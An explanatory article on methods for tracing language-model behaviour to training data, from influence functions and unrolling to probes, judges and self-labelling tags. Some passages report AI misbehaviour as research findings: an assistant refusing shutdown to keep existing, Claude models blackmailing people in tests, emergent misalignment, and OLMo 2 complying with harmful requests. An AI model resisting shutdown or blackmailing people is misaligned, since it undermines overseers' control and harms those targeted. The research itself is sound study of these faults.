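The error in $t$ arises because the formula removes the 10's upward pull on $t$ but not the quarter of the curvature that the 10 supplied. The curvature stays at 1 because the example's own curvature drops out of the derivation when $\varepsilon$ is set to zero. Dividing by 0.75, the curvature without the 10, gives the exact answer, $-1.5 / 0.75 = -2$.

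Most of the error in the predicted change in the query's loss comes from the curvature of that loss. The loss gets steeper as $t$ moves away from 5, with its slope going from $-1$ at $t=4$ to $-3$ at $t=2$. Even with the correct change in $t$, a straight line of slope $-1$ predicts a rise of only 2. Of the total shortfall of 2.5, the curvature accounts for 2 and the underestimated movement of $t$ for 0.5.

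Both errors almost vanish when the example is a small part of the data. If the training set held a thousand copies of each number, removing a single 10 would lower $t$ by 0.0015004, and the formula predicts 0.0015. But removing all thousand copies would again lower $t$ by 2, while their individual scores add up to 1.5. A large training set makes the formula more accurate for single examples but not for large groups, such as a whole source that an investigator plans to delete.

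### What the practical methods approximate

For a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian would have nearly 50 billion billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Koh and Liang instead computed the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ directly, once for each query, and compared the result with the gradient of every training example. This order saves a great deal of computation, but approximating $H^{-1}\nabla f$ and computing the gradients are still demanding. Computing a gradient for every passage in a pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining did.

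| Method | What the score approximates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | The influence function at one checkpoint, with simplified curvature | One costly fit per model, then a gradient for each example searched |
| TRAK | The influence function of a linear stand-in for the model | Several trained models, and compressed gradients from each |
| TrackStar | A ranking by influence, using compressed gradients of equal length | One gradient per example, which later queries can reuse |
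| TracIn | How far the example's training steps lowered the query's loss | A gradient per example at each of several checkpoints |
| LESS | How closely an example's training steps match those that a target task needs | A short fine-tuning run, and compressed gradients at its checkpoints |
| SOURCE | The derivative of the final model through the training run, in a few segments | Checkpoints, and a curvature fit for each segment |
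| MAGIC | The same derivative, without the approximation | A repeatable training run, and a pass back through it for each query |
| Datamodels | The average effect of including an example in a random part of the data | Hundreds of retrained models or more |

**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the influence formula but simplifies the Hessian. It treats the network's layers as independent, which reduces the Hessian to one block per layer. It then builds each block from two much smaller tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This would be exact only if inputs and output gradients varied independently. The eigenvalue correction removes part of the error by keeping the directions from the small tables and measuring the actual curvature along each one. For a layer with 4,000 inputs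 and 4,000 outputs, the full block would contain 256 trillion numbers, while EK-FAC stores 48 million, three times the layer's parameter count. Older methods run a slow iterative calculation for every query, often with thousands of steps, whereas EK-FAC does its slow computation once per model.

**TRAK**, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces computation by compressing the gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it from billions of numbers to a few thousand while approximately preserving the products between gradients. TRAK also treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near the end of training. This turns the problem into a logistic regression, for which the influence formula works well. To reduce noise, TRAK averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. Training these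 models accounts for much of the computation.

**TrackStar** is the gradient-based method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts. It also compresses gradients, after rescaling them as the training optimiser would, and gives less weight to directions that all queries of the same format share. It then scales every gradient to the same length. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that without this step, a few odd examples with very large gradients tend to receive exaggerated scores. The drawback is that a TrackStar score can rank documents but no longer predicts how much the behaviour would change.

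### Following the training run

All these scores take their gradients near the end of training. **TracIn** instead adds up an example's effects over the course of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the ideal score of a training example as the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used that example. If training used one example at a time, the ideal scores of all the examples would add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training.

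Recording the query's loss at every step would mean choosing the query before training began. Garima and colleagues therefore estimate each fall from gradients. A step on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, so to a first approximation it lowers the query's loss by $\eta \, \nabla L(q,\theta) \cdot \nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $q$ is the query. In the worked example, a step on the number 10 from $t=4$ with a learning rate of 0.01 moves $t$ to 4.06. The approximation predicts a fall of 0.06 in the query's loss, and the true fall is 0.058. The practical version of TracIn then makes do with $k$ saved checkpoints:

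$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_{t_i})$$

TracIn's formula needs no Hessian, which makes it easy to implement. It also measures something different from the effect of removing an example. If a corpus contains two copies of a passage, deleting either one may change almost nothing, even though the pair affected the model, while TracIn assigns influence to both.

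TracIn's results depend on which checkpoints are used. When Garima and colleagues used it to look for mislabelled images, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. In another test, a checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the last one did, because by the end the loss had flattened and the gradients were small. Many users still take only the last checkpoint to save computation, which reduces TracIn to the dot product of two gradients.

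*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that step-by-step TracIn almost always gives two identical examples different scores, because the run used them at different moments, whereas the checkpoint version gives them the same score. The checkpoint version is therefore better for estimating the typical effect of removing an example across training runs, while the step-by-step version is better for estimating the effect of removing it from a particular run.

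**LESS**, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts this idea to choosing fine-tuning data. It briefly fine-tunes a small set of added parameters, stores compressed gradients of the candidate examples at several checkpoints, and ranks the candidates by how closely their gradients align with the average gradient of a few examples of the target task. It adjusts for the optimiser. It also ignores gradient size, because short examples tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank too high.

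TracIn's main omission is what happens after each step. A push on the parameters does not simply persist until the end of training, because later steps partly undo it. Unrolling methods keep track of this by differentiating the training procedure itself. If the example has weight $1+\varepsilon$, each step turns the accumulated effect on the parameters into

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\varepsilon} = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{d\varepsilon} \;-\; \frac{\eta_k}{|B_k|} \nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

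where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch, $I$ leaves the effect unchanged, and the last term appears only when the batch contains $z$. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step leaves 90% of an earlier effect in place. An example that the run used only once has lost all but half a percent of its effect fifty steps later. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, about 95% of the effect would remain.

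This recursion also shows when the influence function is right. Suppose training in the worked example starts at $t = 4$ and uses all four numbers at every step. Each step then keeps 90% of the accumulated effect of the 10 and adds 0.15. The total is 0.98 after ten steps and eventually settles at 1.5, the influence function's value. The influence function therefore gives the effect of training to convergence. A real run stops earlier, so in nearly flat directions the influence function overstates how far an example moved the model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) makes the same point, and adds that unrolling can account for changes in the learning rate and for when the example was used in training.

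That paper's own method, **SOURCE**, avoids going through every step by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. **MAGIC** (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, does go through every step. It computes the derivative exactly by working backwards from the query through the whole run, which gives the scores of all training examples at once. The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, and no disk could hold all those states for a large model, so the program saves some and recomputes the rest. MAGIC also requires control of the training run, so if someone else trained the model, an investigator can trace only the further fine-tuning they do themselves. Because MAGIC computes a slope, the worked example's lesson about large removals still applies to it.

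**Datamodels**, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, score examples by retraining models instead of using gradients of this kind. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record the behaviour of each, and fit a linear formula that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present. The weight on each example is its score. Because the scores come from retraining, they require no assumptions about minima or small changes, and they average over randomness in training. But they measure the effect of an example within a smaller dataset, which can differ from its effect in the full set. If the toy model trains on every possible pair from 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average $t$ is 6 for the pairs that include the 10 and 2 for the others. The difference of 4 is twice the effect of removing the 10 from the full set. Nobody can afford the training runs that this method would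 need for large language models.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) recommends the method that comes closest to full unrolling within the available budget. On a small language model, the rank correlation between predicted effects and the results of retraining was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The methods that can search a pretraining corpus were the least accurate, so a high score from one of them is a reason to test a document, not a measurement of its effect.

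### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model larger than a 300-million-parameter image model. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used EK-FAC to apply them to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and a response, and they looked for the pretraining passages that would most raise the probability of the response.

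To compute fewer gradients, they sometimes searched only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This excluded passages that were related to the query in meaning but not in wording, so for most of the study they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages and scored each against many queries at once. Compressing the query gradients caused very little error, which let them hold hundreds of queries in memory.

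The clearest finding was that the most influential passages for larger models were related to the query by meaning, not just by shared words. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Similarly, for a maths problem, the small model's top passage had nothing to do with maths, while the large model's top passages were worked solutions. English passages that influenced the shutdown response had almost no influence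 on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but much more in the larger ones.

The shutdown query bears on the dispute over why Claude models blackmailed people in tests. Anthropic's researchers had found that stories about lifelike AIs were among the strongest influences on a related behaviour long before the company blamed science fiction for the blackmail. In two further queries, where the assistant played a dangerous AI, the top passages were almost all articles about the risks of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-play imitates descriptions in the training data. That is reasonable, but the passage about the man in the desert also fits the rival explanation, that models draw on stories about people. The models in the study were also only pretrained, and smaller than the assistant that gave the answers, so the results concern which text made such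 a response possible and don't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

No single passage explained an ordinary response. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplied the response's probability by about 2.7. Among the eight queries whose distributions the researchers plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, far too little for the model to have learned the response from one document. Influence was still uneven: in the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes this as a small fraction of the data making up most of the influence, but that is true of the top 1% only at the upper end of the range. Famous quotations were the exception. For the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top passages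 all contained the line.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence depended heavily on word order. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored made-up training sentences for their influence on it. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence, even when worded differently. Sentences that put the name first had much less, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so the model would have learned nothing from them about who held it. Grosse and colleagues warned that real training might behave differently, because influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model. Later in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts and found the same one-way learning, which they named the reversal curse. Finding surprising patterns that can then be tested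 by training is a good use of influence scores.

On average, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed about equally to influence. Restricting the calculation to the middle layers tended to turn up passages related by theme, while using the other layers turned up more passages with shared wording. Computing influence on the last layer only, a common shortcut, would therefore miss much of the more abstract influence.

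The published passages look more convincing than the raw rankings were. Passages whose influence was concentrated in a few words often seemed irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues marked them as spurious and usually showed the best of the rest. They did not know whether the odd passages were errors or real effects. They also scored only part of each network, leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between words. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later tested this omission on a very small model, where it lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the adjusted question about the finished model, not against retraining. On that check, EK-FAC matched the slower iterative method and beat the plain product of gradients, whose top passages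 had no noticeable connection with the query.

### Newer tools

Much of the work since then has aimed to make these methods usable outside large companies. Bergson, an open-source library described by Quirke and colleagues, includes the first public versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. It can store compressed gradients on disk, so a team can compute them once and then run new queries with little extra compute. It can also score single tokens, and it uses a loss from reinforcement learning to handle behaviours that only a judge model can recognise.

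In one demonstration, the team took a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text. They used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. Unrolling works best when investigators control the whole fine-tuning run, as they did here.

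Other researchers reverse the calculation by training the finished model a little on its own output, or training it to forget that output, and checking which training passages it now predicts better or worse. This requires no gradients for the training passages, only their losses. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do both and rank passages by the size of the difference in loss between the two resulting models. In their tests on small models, this usually found more influential passages than TrackStar or keyword search. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it does not separate passages that encouraged the output from those that discouraged it.

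### Where social reasoning comes from

The most ambitious public use of Bergson so far traces an ability rather than a single response. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) examines which kinds of pretraining text support Olmo 3 7B's ability to reason about people's feelings and intentions. It measures this ability with SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For comparison, it also uses ARC-Challenge, which tests scientific reasoning, and the social-science and science sections of MMLU, which tests knowledge.

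Scores for individual documents were too noisy to interpret, so the team averaged them by category. A classifier had sorted most of the corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, making 576 categories such as "social life, question-and-answer forum". The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in all, or about half a percent of the corpus, and used TrackStar to compare their gradients with those of the test questions. They expressed each category's average score in standard deviations from the mean of all categories. The whole project, including the sorting and the later tests, took about 37,000 hours on H200 processors.

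Across the 576 categories, scores for SocialIQA correlated only weakly with scores for the other three tests (0.06 to 0.22), while those three correlated strongly with one another (0.76 to 0.86). Literature, social life and customer support scored higher for SocialIQA, and technical documentation scored higher for the other tests. The most extreme category was customer-support text about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA and between 2 and 7 below it for the others. According to the project's page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), documents in this category average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue.

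It is less clear that the difference concerns social reasoning itself. SocialIQA's questions are short stories about people, while the other three tests consist of exam questions, and two of those tests are sections of the same exam. Gradients reflect style as well as content, so some of the difference may be between stories and textbooks. The category scores are also averages over sampled documents that ignore category size, although the largest category in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. A category can therefore score highly because its typical document is helpful, even if it has too few documents to have contributed much to the model.

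To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to forget selected documents. Within each of the 24 topics, they compared forgetting the documents that scored highest for a benchmark with forgetting random ones, running each comparison three times. Forgetting the high-scoring documents lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting random ones, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.2. For the two MMLU sections, the extra drop was about 0.2 points, and both intervals included zero. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

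The method therefore clearly passed its test for one of the four abilities. Forgetting is further training of a finished model, so the experiment did not directly test what happens when researchers delete the data, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents it that way. Further training can damage an ability by disturbing parameters that the ability shares with the documents, even if the model learned the ability from something else. The result is good evidence that the high-scoring documents are closely connected with what Olmo 3 uses to answer SocialIQA, and weaker evidence that a model pretrained without them would be worse at it.

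## Scoring training examples by their text and by the model's internal activations

Computing gradients for every training example takes a lot of computation, so many investigators start with simpler methods. They can search the training text for words that also appear in the model's response, have a second language model grade each example, or compare activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A developer who controls the training can also teach a model to label its own sources. Most of these methods require less computation than influence functions, and some have identified the cause of a fault more reliably. But they mostly measure resemblance, which is weaker evidence of a cause.

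### Searching the text

BM25 is a keyword search that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and longer documents score lower for the same matches. The search needs an index of the corpus but no access to the model. It works well for names and facts, and it beat Chang and colleagues' gradient method at finding passages that state a fact. It works badly for a behaviour such as flattery, which has no fixed vocabulary.

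Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a stricter tool, which looks for exact matches in all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training data. It takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of ordinary length. The team sorted every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so finding a phrase takes a few lookups instead of a scan of the whole corpus. Each search has five steps:

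1. Find every run of tokens in the response that appears word for word in the training data, and drop any that lies inside a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. Long runs and runs with rare words count as distinctive.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the whole prompt and response as the query.

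When an OLMo model solved a competition maths problem, the tool found one line of its calculation in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as a cause of the output, or even as evidence for the answer. Exact matching is enough to check whether some wording appeared in the training data, but it misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code breaks long matches into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

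Searching by meaning often misses the source of a response. In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues added "anti-documents" to their corpus of invented encyclopedia articles. These keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the test questions. Across plain and disguised questions, the best of eleven text-search methods put a valid source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. Combining text search with the model's activations raised this to 42.3%, and a ranker trained on responses with known sources reached 52.2%.

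### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that receives a description of the behaviour and one training example, then scores how much the example might encourage that behaviour. The judge can pick up meaning that keyword search misses, and it needs no access to the trained model.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared a judge with other scoring methods on a problem they had deliberately introduced. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Fine-tuning on such advice produces emergent misalignment, in which a model starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

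| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Share that were bad advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0% |

The judge did best because anyone reading the examples could have told the bad advice from the ordinary chats. On broad behaviours that nobody had planted, other than refusal, none of these methods did much better than random deletion. In the table, the activation method removed slightly fewer of the bad examples than EK-FAC but brought the misalignment rate down to half of EK-FAC's, so finding more bad examples does not guarantee a better result.

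Judging examples by their text is harder when they all look bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. They then tried several ways of choosing a fifth of the data to remove, and retrained 12 times for each. Removing the examples that EK-FAC scored highest lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing those it scored lowest raised it to almost 55%. When they chose examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, removing those at one end of its scores produced no significant change, and removing those at the other end raised the rate to about 47%.

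On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering that mixture by EK-FAC scores worked at least as well, because identifying bad advice is a different task from identifying which bad advice does the most damage. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. The influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by EK-FAC scores.

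Methods that look only at text also give an example the same score for every model. In the same study, influence scores from two training runs of one model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and was sometimes negative for career and educational advice. If different examples matter to different models, a text-only method can find only the influences that the models share.

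Even so, reading the data is often sufficient. *Chunky Post-Training* introduces TURF, a tool for tracing the quirks of Tülu 3 to its post-training data, and reports that the causes were frequently simple. One type of cause was a narrow set of examples representing a broad concept.

### Turning a behaviour into a vector

A probe uses the model's activations, the several thousand numbers that represent each token at each layer. These numbers can be treated as a point in space, and many traits correspond roughly to a direction in that space. Moving the activations in that direction makes the trait stronger.

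Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Building one requires only a plain description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model writes some responses under instructions to display the trait and others under instructions to avoid it. The vector is the average activation of the first group minus that of the second. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 20 prompts and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 responses for each persona, and followed the vectors through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3. The method works only if the model can display the trait on request, so it can fail on early checkpoints whose output is incoherent.

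Researchers check a vector by adding it to the model's activations as it writes (steering) and seeing whether the trait becomes stronger. A vector that passes this check can still affect other behaviours. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a technique that adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, which is meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the parameters. Using vectors for sycophancy and hallucination changed how the models refused requests, and the size of the change depended on the trait. Ranking training data by a sycophancy vector may likewise pick up examples that have more to do with refusal than with sycophancy.

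### Why OLMo 2 stopped refusing some harmful requests

Most tests of attribution use planted faults, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) traced one that arose by accident. Ai2 had released versions of OLMo 2 7B from before and after preference training, along with the 378,000 preference pairs. Before preference training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own, but often complied if the user added a harmless instruction about length or format. For one request, adding a word limit raised the compliance rate from 0% to 95%.

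Xiao and Aranguri ranked the preference pairs in four steps.

1. **Find prompts that show the change.** Another model, Grok 4, wrote 8,000 harmful requests. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each from both checkpoints, with and without an added instruction. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful responses only from the later checkpoint and only with the instruction.
2. **Build the vector for the behaviour.** For each of the 150, they fed both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the activations over all tokens. They subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the compliant response, then averaged the 150 differences.
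3. **Build a vector for each preference pair.** This is the average activation of the accepted response minus that of the rejected one, again in the earlier checkpoint.
4. **Rank the pairs by cosine similarity**, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

If $a(x,y)$ is the average activation for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the behaviour vector $v$, the pair vector $d_i$ and the score $s_i$ are

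$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\left[a(x_j, y_j^{\text{after}}) - a(x_j, y_j^{\text{before}})\right] \qquad d_i = a(x_i, y_i^{\text{acc}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{rej}}) \qquad s_i = \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Preference training favours the accepted response, so $d_i$ roughly indicates the direction in which a pair pushes the model. The score compares that direction with the direction in which the model moved.

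Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for compliance and one for length. Compliant responses are longer than refusals, so the behaviour vector might be $(3, 1)$. If a pair's accepted response complies and is longer than the rejected one, the pair might have the vector $(2, 1)$ and would score 0.99. If the accepted response is a longer refusal, the vector might be $(-2, 1)$, which would score −0.71. But a pair of harmless responses that differ only in length, $(0, 2)$, would score 0.32, although training on it would teach the model nothing about harmful requests.

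The real rankings looked sensible at both ends. In each of the five highest-scoring pairs (0.57 to 0.59), the accepted response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied. Adding the vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations also made that model comply, but again only when the prompt contained an extra instruction.

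To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated preference training from the earlier checkpoint. They measured harmful responses on 120 prompts of the same type from a public collection of real conversations, with 100 responses to each prompt. Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%. The responses in the training data came from 20 models, and deleting every pair that involved any of four of these models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

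Only the 63% figure estimates how much the chosen pairs contributed to the behaviour. Swapping the labels replaces 30,000 examples that teach complying with 30,000 that teach refusing, so it would reduce the behaviour even if the original pairs had contributed little. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's maths score. Dropping four source models removes much more data, amounting to more than a third of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. The choice of models to drop also depended on the ranking method, as each of four methods produced a different set. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 differences individually and kept the highest similarity.

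The probe generally reduced the behaviour more than the two alternatives tested, a judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses and an adaptation of LESS. With the smallest number of deletions, however, both alternatives reduced it more. The pairs at the top of the probe's list were therefore not the most damaging ones, and the probe may not be the best choice for a developer who can delete only a few pairs.

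Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which required sampling 3.2 million responses and scoring each with a language model. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts as the probe, while the judge needed only a short instruction. For a single investigation, the judge may be cheaper than the probe. The probe's advantage grows when investigators already have prompts that show the fault.

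Researchers can make a similar comparison before training, without knowing which behaviour to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) broke activations into many features, each standing for something like a concept, and tested which features differed significantly between preferred and dispreferred responses. These differences suggest what a model might learn from the data. In Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, they pointed to another safety problem, and models trained on the data were indeed easier to trick into harmful responses.

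### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine probes with gradients. An ordinary influence function asks which examples made one particular response more likely, so it can return examples that share that response's incidental wording. Concept Influence instead asks which examples made a concept more active. With $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$ for the strength of the concept on a test input, the score is

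$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

and the minus sign makes it positive for examples that strengthen the concept.

Kowal and colleagues compared two attribution methods on one response from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. They grouped the training data by concept. Ordinary influence functions scored groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking higher, while Concept Influence, using a persona vector for "evil", scored groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime higher.

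Their derivation also explains when a cheap probe should be enough. Leaving out the Hessian reduces the score to

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v^\top M \,\nabla_a L(z)$$

where $-\nabla_a L(z)$ is the example's push on its own activations and the matrix $M$ describes how that push carries over to the test input. The next step is to assume that it carries over unchanged, so that $M$ drops out. The last is to estimate the push by comparing the training response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model would have written by itself:

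$$I_v(z) \approx v^\top\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

This is the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had already proposed for screening data. Dropping the second term as well leaves a plain probe, called the vector filter. The OLMo 2 score has almost the same form, but it uses the rejected response in place of $y'$ and corrects for length. The assumption about $M$ is the doubtful one, because the effect of training on a maths solution may not carry over to a question about revenge.

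The experiments fit this account. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retrained. The methods that need less compute beat ordinary influence functions when the flawed examples were bad medical advice or extreme opinions, which resemble the test questions. When the flawed examples were mistakes in maths problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. On insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only the most influential examples gave about 10.

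Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. The vector filter, the fastest method, also performed best on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

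### Tracing one component of a model

Researchers can also trace a part of the model, instead of its output, to training examples. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for induction heads, small components that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". They used the influence function with EK-FAC, but replaced the query with a measure of how well the head does this and restricted the gradients to the head's own parameters.

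For four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, they scored all the data from the period of training in which the heads form. They then repeated that period with the original data order and random seeds, either ignoring or duplicating the highest-scoring samples (at most 10% of the total). Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had almost no effect.

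Many of the influential samples were repetitive LaTeX, XML, database rows or strings of meaningless characters. A judge would have had trouble finding these without already knowing what an induction head does. The team had a language model extract patterns from the samples and write programs to generate more. Adding the artificial data raised the induction scores of the four models by 10% to 16%.

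Chen and colleagues describe the deleted samples as necessary for the heads, but their other results suggest that the samples mainly affected when the heads developed. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without the samples, and the heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. An investigator who compared the models only while their scores still differed would conclude that the samples were essential, but might find no effect much later.

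Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied a related idea to a decision rather than a component. They used a simple rule with weighted features to summarise how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse, and estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning pairs would change each weight. Single pairs routinely affected several features, and some pairs had their largest effect on a feature they were not meant to change.

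### Models that label their own sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a record of sources into the model. Each training example appears both in its ordinary form and in a version whose prompt starts with a special debug marker and whose response ends with a tag for the example's source dataset. The trained model responds normally unless a developer adds the marker, in which case it also gives a tag.

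The team trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, four through supervised fine-tuning and one through reinforcement learning. On new questions, the built-in tags identified the right dataset about 96% of the time, compared with 57% to 58% for BM25 and 98% to 99% for a separate small classifier trained to sort responses by dataset. The tags were more useful when the model had to answer with a single letter, because the outside methods then had almost no text to work with. On one dataset, the outside methods' accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the tags remained accurate.

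A tag counts as correct if it names the dataset that the test question came from, so these results show that the model can sort questions by dataset, but not that it would have answered differently without that dataset. The best evidence that the tags track where the model learned something comes from questions about invented authors, because only the tagged dataset could have supplied those facts. Both models tagged every one of these questions correctly, even though the questions combined facts in new ways. With real subjects, a model may have learned the answer in pretraining, which had no tag, and would still name one of the five datasets.

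Developers have to add the tags during training, so the method cannot help with an existing model. Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources and warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

### Similarity and causation

Most of these methods measure similarity, which does not show that a training example caused a behaviour. OLMo 2's preference data contained many pairs that favoured compliance and many that favoured refusal, often on similar requests. Comparing vectors can sort the pairs into these groups, but it cannot predict which group will have the stronger effect on the model's behaviour.

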